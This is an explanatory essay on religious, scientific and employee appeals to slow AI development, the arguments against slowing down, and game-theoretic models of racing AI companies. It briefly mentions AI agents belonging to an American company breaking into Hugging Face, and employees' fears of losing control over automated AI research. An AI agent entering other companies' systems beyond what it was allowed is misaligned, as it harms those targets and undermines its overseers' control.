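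Much depends on the word "reckless". If software analyses satellite data and alerts a president that missiles will land in eight minutes, a human still makes the final decision but may have no time to check whether the software is wrong. The signers warn that AI leaves little time for judgement in a crisis and ask states to extend decision time, but they don't say whether their treaty would forbid such software. A government could describe nearly any system it already had as prudent. The declaration's text also contains no ban on autonomous weapons, although *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Castellano Lubov, 2026), a Vatican News report, gives the declaration a longer title that includes them.

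In August, more religious groups renewed their calls for nuclear disarmament because of AI. *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) describes their appeal as coming at a low point for arms control, a few months after the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals expired.

### Slowing down, or stopping

The Rome Declaration also calls on governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown" of AI development through shared mechanisms such as verification. It opposes fully automated *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, unless people can monitor and halt it.

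Two weeks later, more than 1,300 employees of the frontier developers raised the same worry in "Pacing the Frontier", warning that they "could be close to automating AI research" and might then lose the ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By late September close to 1,400 people had signed, including Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, according to Christian (2026), in *Experts*.

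Clarke calls that request vague, and it is also modest. The employees asked only for the means to slow down, so a government could do everything they asked and never use the tools. Starting there makes sense because no developer will trust a rival's pause without some way to check it. But a chief executive could sign the letter without having to change anything at his own company.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Giving up a job is better evidence of sincerity than adding a name to a list, but it doesn't make his warning more accurate, and Amodei, who had access to much the same information, stayed at the company.

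The most far-reaching demand comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

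*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats that demand almost word for word as one of its 33 principles. *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (Hardin, 2026) describes how faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations wrote the declaration in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration covers enforcement in more detail than any of the other appeals. It would make developers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, require independent review of some systems before development, and impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

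The campaign also published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters, in which 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe and, on a separate question, 80 percent preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. The wording probably raised the second figure, since few people would choose against "humans in charge". Neither result measures what voters would give up for a prohibition.

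| Date | Appeal and authors | Addressee | Main demand | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Rome Call: Pontifical Academy for Life; other religions signed later | Developers and institutions | Six ethical principles | None |
| May 2025 | Letter by Moore and Rodriguez | President Trump | Useful AI, but no uncontrollable machines smarter than humans | None; an advisory council |
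| June 2025 | Letter by US Catholic bishops | Congress | A regulatory framework | Federal law |
| October 2025 | Joint Statement: Christian and Jewish leaders | Developers and believers | Five ethical principles | None among the principles |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence: Future of Life Institute | Nobody by name | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence | None beyond the prohibition itself |
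| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration: a coalition of organisations | Developers and lawmakers | The same prohibition, with 32 other principles | Liability, independent review, criminal penalties |
| July 2026 | Rome Declaration: Nobel laureates and others | Governments, developers, international bodies | A treaty on AI in nuclear command; a coordinated slowdown; nuclear disarmament | Treaty, developer liability, verification; no enforcing body |
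| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier": frontier developers' employees | US government | Tools for pacing automated AI development | None; the tools don't exist yet |

### Different reasons for the same demand

These texts differ on why AI needs restraint. For many Christians, the reason is human dignity. The NAE's letter on state laws is based on the belief that people, not machines, are made in the image of God. That belief is a reason to object to unfair hiring software and to machines that kill, whether or not AI threatens humanity as a whole.

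Appeals to stewardship express concern for the world itself. Hollander quotes a rabbinic commentary in which God warns Adam not to ruin the world, because nobody will come after him to mend it. Muslim writers often begin from a related idea, that God made human beings stewards (*khalifa*) of the earth. Hollander also argues that the most important feature of the golem, the artificial man of Jewish folklore, was that people could stop it. This is a religious argument for an off-switch, which secular engineers also want.

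*Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, a Hindu opinion piece in ABP Live, describes the main danger as power without wisdom. It cites the Gayatri Mantra, a prayer for guidance of the intellect, and calls for India to convene religious leaders to discuss AI, alongside practical cooperation between states. If the problem lies partly in people's character, a law can solve only part of it.

Concern about idolatry, the worship of something people have made, is a less reliable reason for slowing AI development. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". Mint reports that he also agrees with Trump that America shouldn't slow development and let China get ahead. He mostly objects to how people might regard and misuse AI, and that objection doesn't determine how fast anyone should build it.

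Coxon and many of the employees give survival as their reason, as the laureates do about nuclear war. Like the secular argument from harm, this reason loses its force if the danger turns out to be small, but a believer who thinks that people must not make themselves gods would still object.

People with different beliefs can sign the same text because a signature commits them to a conclusion, not to the reasons for it. In the late 1940s, the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people of opposed ideologies were agreeing on lists of human rights "on condition that no one asks us why". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later called such results "incompletely theorized agreements" and argued that they let people who will never share a philosophy settle practical questions. The signers also reach one another's audiences. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who attended the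 Rome assembly, said that he might reach a million people but the Pope can reach two billion, according to Religion Watch's *On/File*.

### What breadth costs

Some coalitions hold together by using words that each member can interpret differently, such as "ethical" or "reckless". The Pro-Human coalition wrote more definite principles but asked signatories only to "agree with the spirit" of them, in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. One signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had set up a superintelligence team there a few months earlier. He says he wants only superintelligence that stays under human control, and he may well mean it, but his signature shows how little the text obliges anyone to stop. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, also supported the "spirit" of the principles, and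 published a separate statement adding that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should treat the adoption of AI as inevitable.

Vague demands are also hard to test. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The labs didn't stop, so the appeal had clearly failed. It is harder to tell whether a government has avoided "reckless integration". The conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence are similarly hard to test, because neither text that contains them specifies who would decide when scientists agree or when the public has accepted the risk.

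This matters much more when officials have to write a rule than when campaigners are trying to get a subject onto the agenda. At that earlier stage, the number and variety of signers may impress politicians more than the wording does. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the Rome Declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value depends on governments turning its principles into rules. Governments would then have to decide which uses of AI in nuclear command are reckless, and some of the people who signed in July would probably disagree.

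## Is it wrong to slow down when a rival will not?

People who sign appeals like these usually see competition as a temptation that they have a moral duty to resist. Many of their opponents have moral reasons too. They believe slowing down would wrong citizens left exposed to a hostile state, patients who die waiting for a cure, small companies shut out of the market, or everyone who would have to live under the authority that enforced the limits.

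### The duty to protect citizens

The national-security argument starts from a government's duty to protect its own people, which hardly anyone disputes. If AI will decide much of the military and economic balance, and a hostile state won't slow down, then slowing down gives that state power over the government's own citizens, however good the government's intentions.

Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That May, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI that China controlled.

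Republican leaders sounded more certain in 2026. In March, Speaker Johnson spoke of a duty to "move at the speed that victory demands" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*). In September he told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026), and he repeated the point two days later (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). A Treasury official made the same argument in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

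The national-security argument against slowing down is more than the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, and it is more persuasive for states than for individual researchers. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job working on them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work more zealously. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because a person's deepest commitments are not just one more item to weigh. But George risks mainly his own income, whereas a government that refuses on moral grounds puts its citizens at risk.

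Johnson and the Treasury official assume that China will continue whatever the United States does. Brian Green describes the Chinese government as unwilling to cooperate on limits, which supports that assumption, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither side can settle the question until one country offers to stop if the other does.

The size of the lead matters as well. If American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep working at full speed, a three-month halt would leave the Americans three months ahead. If the Americans instead worked at half speed, their lead would last a year. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months if the leader keeps a fraction *s* of its speed, and somewhat longer if the follower depends on copying the leader. So the argument is strong against a long or open-ended pause by one side,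 and much weaker against a few extra weeks of testing.

Winning the race also protects citizens only if the winner can control what it has built. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and China played no part in the accident. Johnson's argument is strong if loss of control is unlikely, but people who think it is likely should expect Americans to suffer from a race whoever wins. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, which comes from Johnson's own side of politics, calls "beat China" the administration's "master rationale" and argues that people who want to conserve a country's institutions and way of life should be wary of changing them so fast.

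Johnson's position also has a gap. He told CNN that if the companies pushing the frontier want to slow down, "that's fine". But if OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped for six months, China would gain as much as if Congress had ordered it. Either Johnson doesn't expect the companies to slow down much, or he objects mainly to Congress giving the order, which is a concern about government more than about China. Vance's advice to anyone building Frankenstein has the same gap.

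Neither man opposes all restraint. Johnson wants a national framework that, among other things, protects children. The administration has arranged for Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compares this system to the one under President Biden. Taken strictly, the national-security argument rules out only restraint that the rival doesn't share.

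Some of its supporters reply that shared restraint is an illusion. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that the world had five recognised nuclear powers when states ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. It argues that American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to stop the bomb from spreading. The four new nuclear powers are weaker evidence against the treaty than they seem, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and only North Korea joined, cheated and left. Still, a determined state can stay outside a treaty, and with AI one such state might be enough to cause a worldwide disaster.

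### Lives lost by waiting

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was kept from existing. Other self-described accelerationists, who want faster technological progress, argue that delay also prolongs poverty that growth would end.

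Most people who want to slow AI down accept that its benefits are large. Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would harm people whom nobody will ever be able to identify.

A rough calculation can compare the lives a pause in AI development would save with the lives it would lose. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, delaying it by a year would mean about 6 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to about 0.4 points. Evan Hubinger puts the danger above 10 percent, so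 to favor a year's pause on these grounds he would need to believe only that it removes a small part of that danger. Trump calls the danger a hoax, and on that view any delay would only add deaths.

The calculation ignores how many years each person would have gained, and it leaves out people not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts future people, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He added that speed matters more to someone who cares only about people already alive.

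A pause must also reduce the danger to justify the delay. If American companies stop and a Chinese company builds the same system on the same date, patients may wait longer without the danger being reduced. This objection to a pause depends on the same assumption about China that Johnson makes. Andreessen's broader argument that patients will die waiting does not depend on it, because those patients are no better off if China waits too. His argument therefore counts against joint restraint as much as against restraint by one side.

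The word "murder" is the weakest part of the argument. By the same standard, every clinical trial murders the patients who would have benefited from the drug during the trial. Societies accept trials because untested drugs kill people too. But caution also does harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 US law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the notoriously slow offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both can be right, because an industry can thrive even if some people die while waiting for its products to be approved.

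The harm from slowing down also depends on what is slowed. If hospitals adopt AI more slowly, people go without benefits that are already available, while a limit on training delays only the benefits that later models would add.

### Who gains from the rules

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays to explain why some regulation lasts. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for rules that enriched the bootleggers. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023. He compared sincere safety campaigners to the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from regulation to the bootleggers.

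*National Review*'s suspicion of Amodei and Altman follows the same logic. According to The Week, the magazine's editorial warned that the government would "entrench them as virtual utilities", protected from competition as an electricity company often is. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large companies have more influence over common standards than new competitors do. It also notes that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model over fears that now look exaggerated.

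Vance said the companies' pleas for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The article points out that none of the companies had named a model it would delay as a result. Suspicion extends beyond American conservatives. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position.

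A bad motive doesn't make a proposal bad, and the Baptists may have been right about drink. But motives are a good reason to read the details. A $10 million licence takes 10 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $100 million, and 0.02 percent from one that earns $50 billion. Legislators can avoid this disparity by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

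Unlike a costly licence, a cap on how capable new models may be would hold back the leaders and let the others catch up. *National Review* warned both that regulation would entrench Amodei and Altman and that slowing down would let China overtake. These warnings are in tension, because a cap that helped Chinese companies catch up would also help small American companies, unless it restricted those small companies as tightly as OpenAI.

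The entrenchment argument doesn't depend on what China does, and depends very little on how dangerous AI is, because even rules against a real danger could protect established companies. This makes the argument hard to refute, but it also limits it to an objection to badly designed regulation, whether one country adopts it or all of them do. It is hardly a reason against a company choosing to slow down.

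### Thiel's Antichrist

The Blaze also fears that an international agreement would let foreign officials restrict what American AI systems may say. Peter Thiel has developed this fear of distant authority into a theology. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, and was an early investor in OpenAI. He gave private lectures on the Antichrist, four in San Francisco in autumn 2025 and more in Rome in 2026. American and British newspapers reported on the San Francisco lectures from recordings, and he had already explained the main idea to Douthat in June 2025.

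Thiel grants that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could destroy civilisation. He argues that frightened people will therefore want an authority strong enough to stop dangerous research. It would have to cover the whole world to work, so that nobody could escape it or compete with it. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who appears before the end of the world. Thiel expects him to win power by constantly talking about catastrophe and offering "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel therefore considers campaigners who want to halt science more dangerous than scientists. His examples are the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who wants to stop AI development.

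Paolo Benanti, the friar who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, called Thiel's libertarian views "a sustained act of heresy", according to NDTV Profit. Thiel's critics can also use Catholic doctrine to turn the Antichrist charge back on him. In the Catechism, the Antichrist's deception is that "man glorifies himself in place of God", which fits the hope of defeating death through technology at least as well as it fits a regulator.

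A reader who doesn't believe in the Antichrist can still take Thiel's political fear seriously, because a world government with AI surveillance might be impossible to remove. Some thinkers have discussed measures close to what he fears. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered whether humanity might need constant surveillance of nearly everyone to survive technologies that let a few people cause mass destruction.

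But Thiel assumes that worldwide rules would lead to a worldwide ruler, and states have already adopted such rules without one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, and by 2023 its inspectors, who have no power to govern those states, had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Inspecting AI may be harder because software is easier to hide than nerve gas, and the more intrusive the inspections have to be, the stronger Thiel's point becomes. He says less about how the race itself could end in central control. If AI is as powerful as both sides expect, a state or company that wins outright might have the means to rule everyone else.

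Thiel objects to a slowdown shared by all countries because it would need a worldwide enforcer, which he argues would be a tyrant. His objection doesn't apply to a country that slows down alone, but Johnson objects to that because, in his view, China would win. Someone who accepts both arguments has ruled out slowing down either alone or together.

### Why Niebuhr expected appeals to fail

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, was a pastor in Detroit for 13 years while Henry Ford's car factories were growing there. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he argued that individuals can sometimes put other people's interests before their own, but that nations, classes and other large groups rarely do. A person can see a neighbour's need and feel ashamed of ignoring it, while a group is less able to criticise itself or understand outsiders, and its members' loyalty makes it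 more selfish still. He wrote that patriotism turns "individual unselfishness into national egoism", because the nation uses its citizens' sacrifices to pursue its own advantage.

This describes the national-security argument rather well. Johnson may be sincere about his duty to Americans, but a policy that follows from it may still put everyone else at risk. It also describes AI companies, where people of conscience work for organisations that keep racing. Deseret News (2026) notes that at least a quarter of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did so anonymously, and takes this as a sign that their message was unwelcome.

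Niebuhr criticised religious idealists and social scientists who expected goodwill or education to bring about justice gradually. He thought a powerful group gives up an advantage only when others use power against it, through votes, strikes, boycotts or laws. If he was right, neither a pope's appeal to the consciences of chief executives nor the executives' own promises will achieve much by themselves. The same reasoning supports Leo's demand that states hold companies to account. Moral appeals are still useful, because Niebuhr thought people need something close to religious fervour to take on entrenched power. They work by moving voters and legislators, who can then compel a company to act.

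Niebuhr's account offers less support for expecting states to restrain themselves, because states are also groups and no legislature governs them. In a 1949 essay, he dismissed world government as an illusion, arguing that it would need a sense of community among peoples that no constitution could create. People can therefore quote him to support both domestic regulation and suspicion of China.

At least one state has restrained itself at great cost while its rivals did not. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, after a campaign in which Quakers and evangelicals were prominent, while other countries continued theirs. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort to suppress the trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for about 60 years. But the ban took an act of Parliament, and the sacrifice did not put Britain's survival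 at risk because it had the strongest navy in the world. American officials say they cannot count on the same security if they hold back on AI.

### Leo's reply to the realists

Vance, a Catholic convert, told Douthat that the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. Leo answers arguments like Vance's in paragraphs 205 and 218 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he rejects "false realism" but asks for "verifiable guarantees".

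Leo wants guarantees that others can check, so he is not relying on a rival's honesty. That largely answers Johnson's objection, because an American slowdown would then come with evidence of a Chinese one. The Blaze concedes that Amodei also wants verifiable agreements and acknowledges the danger of letting China gain an advantage. The Fudan analysis describes both countries' participation as essential. Leo's position is a weaker answer to Andreessen and Thiel. The patients Andreessen invokes would wait just as long under a verified agreement, and Thiel would see the inspectors as the beginning of the authority he fears.

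Until the guarantees in Leo's condition exist, a government still has to decide what to do. The national-security argument gives it a serious reason not to stop alone for long, but no reason to avoid measures that reduce its lead little or not at all, such as securing models against theft, reporting accidents promptly and keeping AI agents away from other companies' computers during testing.

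## Why does competition weaken promises that companies want to keep?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin*, their study of competing technology firms, with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

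Both men may well have meant what they said. In a *collective action problem*, everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. A company in that position can want a slower race and still have good commercial reasons to speed up.

### Two firms and one prize

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two firms compete for a market worth 100. Each can either race or hold back by testing every model thoroughly before building the next. If both race or both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10.

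Racing also makes a disaster more likely. The chance is 2 percent if both hold back, 10 percent if one races and 20 percent if both race. In a disaster, each firm gets no share of the market and loses an amount *D*. A firm's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × its share − *p* × *D*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. With *D* = 100, for example, a firm that races alone can expect 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 100 = 71.

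| One firm's expected payoff (*D* = 100) | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 47 | −1 |
| Firm races | 71 | 20 |

A firm gets 24 more by racing if its rival holds back, and 21 more if its rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 20 each, although they could have had 47 each, with a tenth of the danger, if both had held back.

If the two chief executives publicly promise to hold back, all four numbers stay the same unless there is a penalty for breaking the promise. An executive who trusts the rival completely still gains 24 by breaking it, and one who expects the rival to cheat gains 21. A company that breaks its promise may lose some goodwill, but in this example the goodwill would have to be worth more than 24 to outweigh the gain in both cases.

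A moral appeal works by raising *D*, which can include the weight that a company's leaders give to harm suffered by other people. If the rival races, racing is better when 40 − 0.2*D* is more than 9 − 0.1*D*, or when *D* is below 310. If the rival holds back, racing is better when 81 − 0.1*D* is more than 49 − 0.02*D*, or when *D* is below 400. So a firm races whatever its rival does if *D* is below 310, and holds back whatever its rival does if *D* is above 400.

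When *D* is between 310 and 400, each firm prefers to do the opposite of the other. At *D* = 350, a firm that expects its rival to hold back gets 46 by racing and 42 by holding back. If it expects the rival to race, it loses 30 by racing too and only 26 by holding back. Each firm then has a reason to insist that it will never slow down, hoping the other will hold back.

An appeal can therefore change how executives feel without changing what they do. An executive whose *D* rises from 100 to 300 cares three times as much about disaster and still races. But the concern needed may not be extreme. If a disaster would mean a loss of 10,000 for the rest of the world on the same scale, a firm that counted slightly more than 3 percent of that loss, on top of its own 100, would pass 400.

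Persuading only one firm also cuts the chance of disaster, from 20 to 10 percent. But the payoff of the firm that ignored the appeal rises from 20 to 71, and unless disaster strikes, it has nine times its careful rival's revenue to spend on the next model.

A law works by adding a penalty for racing. The European Union, for example, can fine AI companies that break its rules. At *D* = 100 the expected penalty must exceed 24, so if a regulator catches three racers in ten, the fine has to be above 80. A penalty works even on executives who care about no one else, and if it applies to both firms, each ends up with 47 instead of 20. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that forces it not to race, even though it could already stop alone, because the law would also bind its rival. Vance ignores this difference when he advises anyone building Frankenstein to stop.

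Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, described responsible development as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believed that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, and they identified five conditions that make cooperation easier. Four of them concern the payoffs in the table:

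- a large gain when everyone holds back (here 47),
- a small loss for a firm that holds back alone (−1),
- a small gain for a firm that races alone (71), and
- a large shared loss when everyone races (20).

The fifth condition, trust, doesn't help with these numbers, because a firm does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back. Trust would help if the 71 fell below 47 and the other numbers stayed the same, for instance because customers deserted a firm that raced while its rival held back. Each firm would then prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same.

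### What a small lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how much safety to give up, whereas the firm in the example either races or doesn't. Each team has some level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins and builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

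Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The weaker team can still win by cutting safety, and will do so as long as it prefers a riskier victory of its own to a safer one by the leader. The leader must then cut safety too to stay ahead. The cuts stop when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the winner's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With *e* = 0.5, it is 60 percent. A moral appeal could therefore also help by making competitors less hostile to each other, even if it didn't make any of them more afraid of disaster.

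Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. If that holds for AI companies, publishing what each can do might make the race more dangerous.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes an assumption behind this result, that the highest scorer is certain to win. The paper is about states, but the mathematics also applies to firms. In its model, the highest scorer is only more likely to win, and a number *m* measures how much a lead improves the odds. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at *m* = 1 and 98 percent at *m* = 20.

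When competitors learn how capable their rivals are, those who are far apart can relax, while those who are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that making capabilities public lowers the overall risk unless the race is highly decisive. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves.

Competition between AI companies hasn't been very decisive so far. Several sell similar products, and the lead has changed hands repeatedly. That could change if AI systems took over AI research, because a company a few months ahead might use its better system to extend its lead. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" feared losing control at that stage, and these models suggest competitive pressure would also be strongest then.

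People respond to falling behind even when millions of dollars aren't at stake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Unsafe development paid more immediately but built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants who fell behind chose it more often. The researchers concluded that attitudes to risk alone did not explain these choices, and that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when outsiders would suffer.

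### Promises with a penalty attached

Not all risk-taking needs a remedy. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a race in which firms must complete a number of development steps to win. Safe firms pay an extra cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe firms move at a higher speed *s* but may lose everything they have gained. Firms copy whichever strategy earns more, so that strategy spreads.

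When the finish is near and the prize is large, the outcome depends on how the unsafe firm's risk compares with two thresholds, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the unsafe firm's speed relative to a safe firm's. If cutting corners makes a firm 50 percent faster, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the firms do better if they all take the risk, because the prize arrives sooner. Above 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads on its own. Between the two, firms race even though they would all be better off playing safe.

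A regulator who punishes every risk would therefore slow useful work in the low range. Han and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Firms choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, and other firms or an institution punish those that join and then break it. In the model, this led to good outcomes in every version of a short race.

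The title could mislead an executive looking for an argument against regulation, because firms choose whether to join the agreement but then face a penalty if they break it. AI companies' usual voluntary commitments have no such penalty, and the companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development that lacked adequate safeguards. The warning about over-regulation also depends on firms bearing their own risks. A company's willingness to accept a 20 percent risk of disaster doesn't make that risk acceptable if the disaster would kill people outside the company.

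### How fast, and with how many competitors?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition by modeling three companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they follow the common rule that would be best for the companies themselves, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

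Gan separates two causes of the gap in the chance of catastrophe. Each company wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Removing the contest for the prize first would close over 90 percent of the gap. That share depends on which cause he removes first, and it averages 65 percent across the two orders.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model's companies would choose to race at the assumed speed. These figures shouldn't be mistaken for forecasts. Gan shows how attractive the prize would have to be for rational companies to race that fast, but he doesn't show that the prize is what drives real companies. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

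In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so most of the benefit of a common rule is lost. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the usual share in the model, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent if they keep racing. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in his model the companies keep racing.

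Gan also finds that each company races harder when there are more companies. Similarly, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that the industry has a fixed amount of resources and finds that dividing it among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. It also finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a disaster that a rival causes.

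These models complicate the objection from Andreessen and *National Review* that regulation would entrench the largest companies, because in both models having fewer competitors is safer. However, neither model covers what a few dominant companies might do with their power.

### When firms can watch each other

Companies can repeatedly slow down or speed up as they watch their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that do this while safety improves at a steady pace *g*, between 0 (no progress) and 1 (the firms' top speed). Danger begins when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research and institutions can handle. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

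The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, measured by a single number called the effective hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can, and racing regardless of the danger no longer makes sense for either. Between the two limits, both racing and the safe pace are stable. In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is one half and the hazard is 0.9, which lies between the limits of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing, and that small loss is enough to keep it from slowing down.

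In this middle range, an appeal could succeed without changing anyone's values, if it convinced each firm that the other was about to slow down. Changing values would help too. The firms in the model care only about profit, and the paper notes that they would find restraint easier if they counted any of the harm to society.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it can break an agreement and build a lead before its rival reacts. The outside monitors that Amodei promised in September would shorten this delay.

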